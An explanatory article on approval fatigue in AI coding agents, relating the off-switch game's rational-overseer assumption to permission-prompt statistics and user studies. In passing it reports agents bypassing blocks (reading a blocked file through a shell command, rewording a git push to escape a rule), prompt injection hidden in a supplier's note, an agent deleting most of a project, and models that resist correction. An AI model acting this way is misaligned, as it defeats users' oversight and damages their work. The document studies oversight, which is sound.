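# Approval fatigue, inattentive users and the off-switch game's assumption of a rational overseer

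## What does the off-switch game assume about the person who is asked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, opening web pages and sending messages. Some of these actions do harm that the user cannot undo, so many commercial agents ask for permission before certain actions. Each request, called a permission prompt, lets the user allow or refuse one action. This safeguard depends on how well people answer. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model introduced in 2016, describes when a machine should accept such a check. In its basic form, the model assumes that the person judges perfectly.

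### What the user sees

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs in a programmer's terminal. Suppose it has changed some code and needs to run the project's tests. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, a box appears, headed "Bash command" (Bash is a language for typed commands). The box shows a short description, "Run the test suite", the command, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four choices: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

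These answers differ considerably in scope. A plain yes approves one command. "Don't ask again" saves a rule in the project's settings that lets matching commands run without a prompt, including in later sessions. For file edits, the permission lasts only until the session ends. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. A no stops the agent's turn unless the user types a comment, in which case the agent receives the reason and keeps working.

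Whether a prompt appears depends mostly on the type of action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode reads files without asking, but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and whenever it cannot determine what a command does. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, while Enterprise sessions still start in Manual.

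Other products ask for approval in different situations. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. OpenAI's Codex lets commands run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks when one needs to reach outside it. The code editor Cursor asks when it estimates that the risk is high. Most commonly, users can allow or refuse an action and have their choice remembered. The prompts also vary in what they show. Some agents show the exact change to a file, many show the raw command on one line, and a few ask little more than "Allow this action?", which Wang and colleagues think leaves the user more or less guessing.

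Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, manually tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, granting each a few permissions and observing its actions. Four of the five at least sometimes asked the user to decide. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking; according to the browser's log, the system had marked the step as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between a stream of prompts and an automatic reviewer that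 they can barely see or control.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many permission prompts, most of them for harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking permission for each action.

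### The off-switch game

The model comes from a different worry, which is that a machine pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change if the machine's goal were to serve a person and it was unsure what that person wanted.

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action, and U is the action's value to the human, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. If it waits, the human either allows the action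 or stops it. Both players receive the same payoff because the robot's aim is the human's good.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would stop it | Payoff if the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the chance that the human allows an action of value U. Asking is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, where E means the expected value under the robot's belief. Without asking, the robot can get E[U] by acting or zero by switching off, and it would take whichever is larger. The deference incentive, Δ, is the difference:

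Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive the robot does better to ask. When it is negative the robot serves the human better by deciding alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a rational overseer, who allows an action exactly when it is no worse for them than stopping it, so π(U) is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is negative. They prove in a few lines of arithmetic (Theorem 1) that with such an overseer Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

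Split the robot's expectation into its good and bad parts. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where U is positive, each weighted by its probability, and let L be the expected loss from the cases where U is negative, written as a positive number. Then:

- Acting at once is worth G − L, because the robot takes the good cases and the bad ones together.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth G, because the overseer lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones.
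- So asking beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Its lead over the better of the two is the smaller of these numbers, and Δ = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can fall below zero, so Δ cannot either. If the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, G and L are both above zero, and so is Δ. "The Off-Switch Game" compares this result with a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's answer, which shows the robot whether U is above or below zero.

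Suppose a coding agent has written a command to clear out an old build folder. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the folder holds only leftovers, in which case clearing it is worth 10 to the user. There is a 10% chance that the folder also holds work the user has saved nowhere else, and then clearing it is worth −50. The expected gain G is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the expected loss L is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Acting at once is worth 4 and switching off is worth 0. Asking a rational overseer is worth 9, so Δ is 5, which equals the expected loss that the check removes.

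If the agent put the chance of lost work at 1%, L and Δ would both drop to 0.5. If it thought the odds were even, acting would be worth −20, and the agent would drop the command if left to itself. Asking would still be worth 5, because the user would approve the command in the half of cases where it is good. "The Off-Switch Game" reports the same pattern when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve. The incentive to ask grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the average of its belief moves away from zero in either direction.

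The result depends on the human's answer being related to U, the action's value. If the two were unrelated, as when lightning trips a switch, the expected value of asking would be some fraction of E[U], and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing for itself.

### Allowing for mistakes: the Boltzmann policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think that people are rational overseers. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone; it would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the child a big red off switch. To let the human err, they replaced the all-or-nothing policy with a smooth curve:

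π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A person who answers in this way is called Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics with the same exponential form. β measures how noisy the person's answers are. At β = 0 the person follows the rational policy, and as β goes to infinity the answers approach a coin flip. (Many other papers use the inverse, so a higher β there means a more rational person.) For any β in between, an action worth zero has an even chance of approval, and the chance of a wrong answer falls roughly exponentially as the action's value moves away from zero.

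In the build-folder example, the overseer errs less often when more is at stake. With β = 10, the overseer refuses the harmless clean-up about 27% of the time and allows the destructive one about 0.7% of the time. With β = 50, these error rates are 45% and 27%.

"The Off-Switch Game" uses this curve because human decision-making is complex and hard to model, and the aim was to model "a very simple kind of suboptimality", meaning a person who occasionally errs when little is at stake. The curve also covers the whole range from perfect judgement to pure chance with one number, β, which makes it possible to work out how the robot's incentive to ask weakens, and can turn negative, as β rises. The paper gives no data on how people answer, and whether users of real agents err in this pattern is an empirical question.

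### A permission prompt as a move in the game

The game is abstract enough to cover a permission prompt, and the parts line up as follows.

| In the game | In a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The robot acts at once | The command runs with no prompt, because a saved rule or the current mode lets it |
| The robot proposes the action and waits | The permission prompt appears and the command is on hold |
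| The robot switches itself off | The agent drops the command without showing it to the user |
| The human allows the action | The user answers yes |
| The human stops the robot | The user answers no |
| U | What running the command is worth to the user, compared with not running it |

The game does not match approval prompts exactly. A refusal seldom ends the work, so the game's payoff of zero has to stand for whatever the user gets when this command does not run, including the result of the agent's next attempt. The game also has no counterpart to "Yes, and don't ask again", which lets the user move a whole class of later commands from the second row of the table to the first.

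The robot in the game decides to ask because it is unsure, whereas in Claude Code the software around the model decides when to ask, following fixed rules. Anthropic stresses that instructions to the model do not change what those rules allow. Δ therefore describes a designer's reason to build the prompt as much as a model's reason to accept it. The model can still sometimes affect whether a rule applies through how it writes a command. A rule that requires a prompt for commands beginning with `git push` does not match the same operation written as `git -C . push`, and the user's other settings then decide what happens. Microsoft's Agent Framework is closer to the game. Wang and colleagues report that it lets an agent refer a decision to a human when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold.

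The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's only aim is the human's good. If hostile text on a web page redirects an agent, the agent no longer meets that assumption, and this is one of the cases where a user most needs the approval prompt to work. In such cases, the prompt protects the user whether or not the agent has any incentive to ask.

### What a rational overseer has to do

Theorem 1 requires an overseer who, when asked, refuses every harmful action and no good one. That is a catch rate (the share of harmful actions refused) of 100% and a false-refusal rate (the share of good actions refused) of zero. A person at a keyboard must therefore read the prompt, understand it, know what the action will lead to, and answer according to the value of the result. A failure at any of these steps breaks the link between the answer and U.

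Reading the request is the least of these requirements, and people do not always do it, even by their own account. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. These are self-reports, so the share who read carefully is probably somewhat overstated.

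A user can read a whole request and still not understand it. Long one-line commands are hard to interpret even for programmers, and short ones can be just as hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper counts uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31 of the 290 problem reports it covers.

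Knowing the consequences is harder still, because they may depend on facts the prompt doesn't show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so the user couldn't detect the problem from the prompt, however carefully they read it.

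Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing facts matter by having 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 39 of 120, and scores on questions about what was going on rose from 57.1% to 76.7%. The tasks were invented and unsafe requests were far more common than in ordinary use, so the rates do not apply to daily work. The drop does suggest that a good part of the error came from what the prompt left out, though a good part remained even when volunteers had the instructions and full log.

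Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this kind of knowledge in their definition of the human, who knows U. A person can be rational in the everyday sense without having it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but withholds some of the information. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following payoffs.

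| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best the user can do is refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff over all cases is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about new-version code, which might crash the machine. So the assistant has a reason to bypass even a user who makes no mistakes. If the prompt stated which version the code suits, the user could allow only the two good combinations, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, leaving the decision to a rational human is again optimal.

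The off-switch game also assumes that an overseer who has read and understood the request and foreseen its consequences will decide only on the value of the action. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click every ten seconds or so cancels the speed the agent was meant to bring. Someone in that mood may approve a command just to get back to work, and the agent cannot tell that approval from one based on a judgement about the command.

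### Free questions, asked once

That complaint also concerns the assumption that asking itself does not reduce the payoff. In the payoff table, an action the human allows is worth U, the same as if the robot had acted without asking. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave list this as one of three assumptions that the result depends on, along with the human's rationality and the single round of play. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the game; a corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) They argue that small changes to any of the three can produce an agent that resists correction.

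If each interruption reduces the user's payoff by c, the incentive to ask a rational overseer becomes min(G, L) − c. The agent that saw a 10% risk in clearing the build folder should still ask unless c is more than 5. The one that saw a 1% risk should go ahead without asking if c is more than 0.5, a twentieth of what the clean-up is worth. Much of what coding agents ask about is similarly low-risk.

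The game's limit to a single round may matter more for permission prompts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model a one-shot decision problem and leave sequences of decisions to later work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a variant in which the human first signals a preference to the robot, also ends by suggesting a repeated version. In a single round, nothing the robot does can alter π. But a programmer may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon, and with approval fatigue, the later answers depend on how many prompts came before. Each prompt then reduces the attention the user will bring to the next, and Δ does not include that loss.

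## How often do users approve prompts, and how often do they switch them off?

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the share at 93% in March 2026. By August it was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company took this high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either number, so the rise from 93% to 97% may not mean that users became less careful. The models may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, and the users who still saw prompts may have been a different group, since others had moved to auto mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells Claude Code, which includes the automatic reviewer that replaces the user in auto mode. In both posts, it cites the approval rate as a reason to use that reviewer.

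### Why 97% approval does not prove inattention

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. The share that a user refuses is then

refusal rate = h × catch rate + (1 − h) × false-refusal rate

Anthropic's logs give the left-hand side, about 3%, but none of the three quantities on the right. Very different users could produce the same figure, as these invented ones do:

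| Harmful requests | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The users in the last two rows face equally risky requests and refuse equally often, but one catches every harmful request and the other catches none. The approval rate limits the share of harmful requests a user can catch only when harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 10% of requests were harmful, someone who refused 3% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If less than 3% were harmful, the same user could have caught them all.

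They probably do make up less than 3%, judging by tests of automatic reviewers. Anthropic ran its reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of them, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It also blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for OpenAI's Codex. The Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

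A reviewer can approve about 99% of ordinary requests and still catch most of the harmful ones. Claude Code's users refuse more than about 1% of requests, which suggests that many of their refusals have little to do with danger. A user may refuse because they would rather do the step differently or have just thought of something to add. The comparison is rough, since company staff and ordinary customers may get different requests.

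Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them requests that are certainly harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval before starting work, against 3% of individual permission requests. Evidently users do not approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a command such as `npm test`. A safe plan can still be the wrong design, and rejecting it early is easier than undoing the work later. The gap therefore does not show that users skip reading commands.

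Independent data also suggest that users pay attention to plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work in public repositories. Presenting a finished plan accounted for only 0.1% of the agent's tool calls (its individual actions), but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans, since a plain refusal stops the agent's turn.

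### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

The approval rate covers only prompts that still appear, and many users have switched some off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*`, which allows every command that begins with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, Anthropic regards the rule as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who have a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly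 everyone with a rule has one that lets arbitrary code run; if they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have one.

Claude Code users can also turn off all prompts by using bypass permissions mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is a loose measure of risk because it includes both users who once exempted `npm test` and users who never see a prompt.

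All these figures predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5% let Claude Code run any Python command without a prompt, 14.4% any command for Node, which runs JavaScript, and 22.2% the `rm` command, which deletes files. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbids anything. Developers normally keep these files out of shared code, so the sample may over-represent people who are careless about settings. Each file also covers only one project.

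The rules are broad partly because Claude Code suggests them. UpGuard notes that it offers to save a rule when similar requests recur, and that this rule may cover a command with any arguments. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among Codex users inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of whom allow every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file had a standing approval for starting a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

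The base-rate objection is weaker against these settings. A user may have judged a command before approving it, but exempting all Python commands also approves future ones that the user has not seen. Such an exemption can still be sensible when interruptions do more harm than they prevent, or when the agent runs in a disposable container, where it can do little damage. Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in such a container.

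### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints give a clearer picture than usage figures of what happens when an agent errs with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports about 13 agent products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

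*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In the others, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a handful of reports are counted in both groups. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could delete some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

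The software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model itself to 168, so the user's review was the least common of the three causes. In many cases, a more attentive user could not have stopped the agent, because it worked around the restriction without triggering a prompt. For instance, when a rule blocked the built-in tool for reading a file, some agents read the file with a shell command.

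The reports cannot show how risky it is to switch prompts off, because people write them when something has gone wrong and nobody has counted the sessions without prompts that ended well. Anthropic has compared harm in manually approved and automatically reviewed sessions, but it gives no figure for sessions with no check.

### What users say they do

Logs record what people clicked, but not whether they read the request first. Salerno and colleagues asked people directly, in interviews and a survey. In the survey, 107 respondents answered the questions about permissions, and another eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

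Nearly half of the 107 respondents said they read requests carefully, but they could choose several answers, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low, because people were reporting their own lapses. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another, who checks each request before approving it, called the work exhausting.

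The survey also found that users are more careful with some requests than others. 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% with requests they had not expected. Some look at only part of the prompt: 31.8% check which file it names, and 25.2% look at the command or title. Such a user may approve fifty test runs with little attention and still stop at a deletion. That would be a reasonable use of limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous. But users would probably approve a request to run `python3 setup.py` or to send report.csv to an approved recipient, even if it was harmful.

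What people say also conflicts somewhat with how they configure their agents. In the survey, 69.2% said they are less likely to grant permission to delete files than other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. In UpGuard's sample, more than a fifth of the settings files let the agent delete files without asking. The survey and the sample cover different people, and a developer may allow deletion in one unimportant project but not in others. Still, a user who would be wary of a deletion prompt won't see it if an old rule suppresses it.

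Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, and they warn that volunteers may have stronger views about permissions than most users. This could bias the results in either direction, since the volunteers may include both worried users and irritated ones.

In the interviews, people said they approved requests because they had a deadline or had seen the same prompt too often. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure and should not, on its own, count as a lasting preference. If they are right, the designer of a tool that learns from past clicks could mistake fatigue for consent.

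### From approving steps to watching the agent

There is a more favourable reading of the same behaviour. Perhaps experienced users stop approving each step because they have learned to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. The main evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which tracks Claude Code users by the number of sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions rise as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

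Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt the agent because they can redirect it at the next prompt, while users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it to redirect it.

That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence. If interrupting replaces saying no at a prompt, interruptions would rise even among users who watch no more closely than before. Anthropic mentions two other possible causes: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards approving each step. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten, so the curve may not show how any one person changes.

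The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same numbers less generously, saying that experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Even at their higher rate, they interrupt fewer than one turn in ten. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

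Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the common reasons listed mostly involve people steering the work. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

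Baumann and colleagues found similar involvement in their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in Claude Code sessions, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Far more often, they objected after the agent had finished. About 46% of prompts contained a correction, a rejection or a report that something did not work. This rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept, so people who leave nearly all the coding to an agent evidently still look at what it produces.

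These developers were early adopters, about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that logged them, and a language model labelled the objections. The objections also tend to concern visible faults, such as a feature that is still broken. Although users objected often, the saved code had more new vulnerabilities when the agent had written nearly all of it. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner and found 0.47 per 1,000 lines in that code, against 0.12 in code written entirely by people.

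In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people evidently do both, perhaps depending on the task.

In the off-switch game, the human decides before the robot acts, but a user who watches and interrupts is responding to something already under way. A command can delete a folder before the user has read its name. This matters little for most of an agent's work, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. But in the file-damage reports where the outcome was clear, 40% of the losses and leaks were beyond recovery. Watching and interrupting may therefore be a good substitute for approving routine edits, but it is a poor one for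 deletions and uploads, which are often over before the user can react.

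## Do programmers catch a dangerous command or a hidden defect?

Most testers in an Anthropic coding study approved a dangerous command. Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

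Anthropic also gave the commands to the automatic reviewer that stands in for the user in auto mode. The reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

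Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it allowed were evidently harder for people to spot too, or perhaps less plainly dangerous.

### What the 13.6% measures

With a sample this large, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how closely the testers' situation resembled an ordinary user's. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not harm their own work. A tester who assumed the machine was disposable had some reason to click yes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Even the off-switch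 game's rational overseer might have approved the command, because that overseer allows any action that is no worse for them than stopping it, and these testers may have had nothing to lose if the test machine was wrecked.

Other features of the experiment probably made refusals more likely. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful requests look routine. People guarding their own files probably catch blatant commands more often than the testers did, but we can't estimate how much more often from this experiment.

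The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers". The article does not say how experienced they were or list the commands they saw. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger who reproduces the chart, finds the result believable. He points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

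Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would catch about as many dangerous commands as they did. The testers probably did better than chance, because Claude Code's users refuse only about 3% of prompts in real use. If the testers were similar, they refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as an ordinary one.

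Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average could also describe very different groups of people. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly every such command, while the rest would catch none. Or perhaps everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an agent that could recognise careful users would have good reason to ask them, but in the second, no user would be more careful than the others.

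### Why refusals fell during a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people do worse as sessions get longer, which fits approval fatigue.

The testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts, since every earlier one had presumably been harmless. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible share of harmful prompts as equally likely. After 50 harmless prompts, they should put the chance that the next is harmful at 1 in 52, or about 2%. They might then stop reading even if they were not tired. A break in the session would help to distinguish fatigue from learning, since rest should restore a tired person's attention but would not change what they had learned.

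A third possibility is that no individual tester changed much. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who had answered 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position or how many testers were in each group.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, so whatever caused the fall accounts for only a small part of the failure. Fatigue built up during the session cannot explain most of the approvals, though some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work.

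### A game in which players expect threats

People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Some are routine, such as `git status`, and others would do damage or expose passwords. Players lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and either mistake freezes the game for a couple of seconds.

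*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer.

The main reason for the difference is probably that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so a player making ten decisions would see three or four. Players also knew from the start that threats were coming, and they had a score to protect. Anthropic's testers saw one threat, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts, and had no warning. The players had also chosen to play, many of them after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they may have known more about security than most.

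If Anthropic's commands were as blatant as the game's destructive ones, most of its testers could probably have recognised them by reading them carefully. The 13.6% would then mainly reflect the testers' attention and motivation, and to a lesser extent their lack of knowledge.

Players also blocked safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to where the project downloads its packages 59% of the time. scalex.dev gives such rates only for a few commands that players often blocked, so we don't know how often players blocked safe commands overall. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. Part of the game's higher catch rate therefore came from players blocking more commands overall, including safe ones.

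Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, an ordinary-looking command. They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that its script would send data to an outside server. scalex.dev suggests that players may not have read the log closely. Others may have read it but missed what the script did, since recognizing that takes some knowledge of shell commands, especially under time pressure. The game recorded only the click, so its data can't distinguish between these two failures.

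### Hidden defects in finished code

A laboratory study of code review, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), came closer to separating them. It began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. The interviewees said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had been doing well. Some did this knowingly, while others noticed only afterwards, including one whose AI had cited an article that did not exist. They could also stay busy without judging anything. One described long exchanges in which they mostly wrote "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

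The researchers then watched 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and one with a visible defect that made the checks fail. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, so they could hardly overlook the visible failures. The researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

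Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. One said the results made them suspect "a trap", so they checked more thoroughly. About nine in ten did some checking of their own in both rounds, but they recognised the defect much more often in the second. Practice may also have helped.

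The rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill, and 75% of participants fixed it. In another, the code merged back-to-back classes in a timetable because a comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and only one participant in twelve fixed it.

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

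Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant's checking got. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where the check failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| They checked in general terms, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
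| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Inattention fits the first row best. The last three rows describe people who were trying but didn't have the right idea, misread the evidence or didn't find the right repair. The 23 general checks are ambiguous, because someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may be saving effort or may not know what else to try. Skill mattered. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

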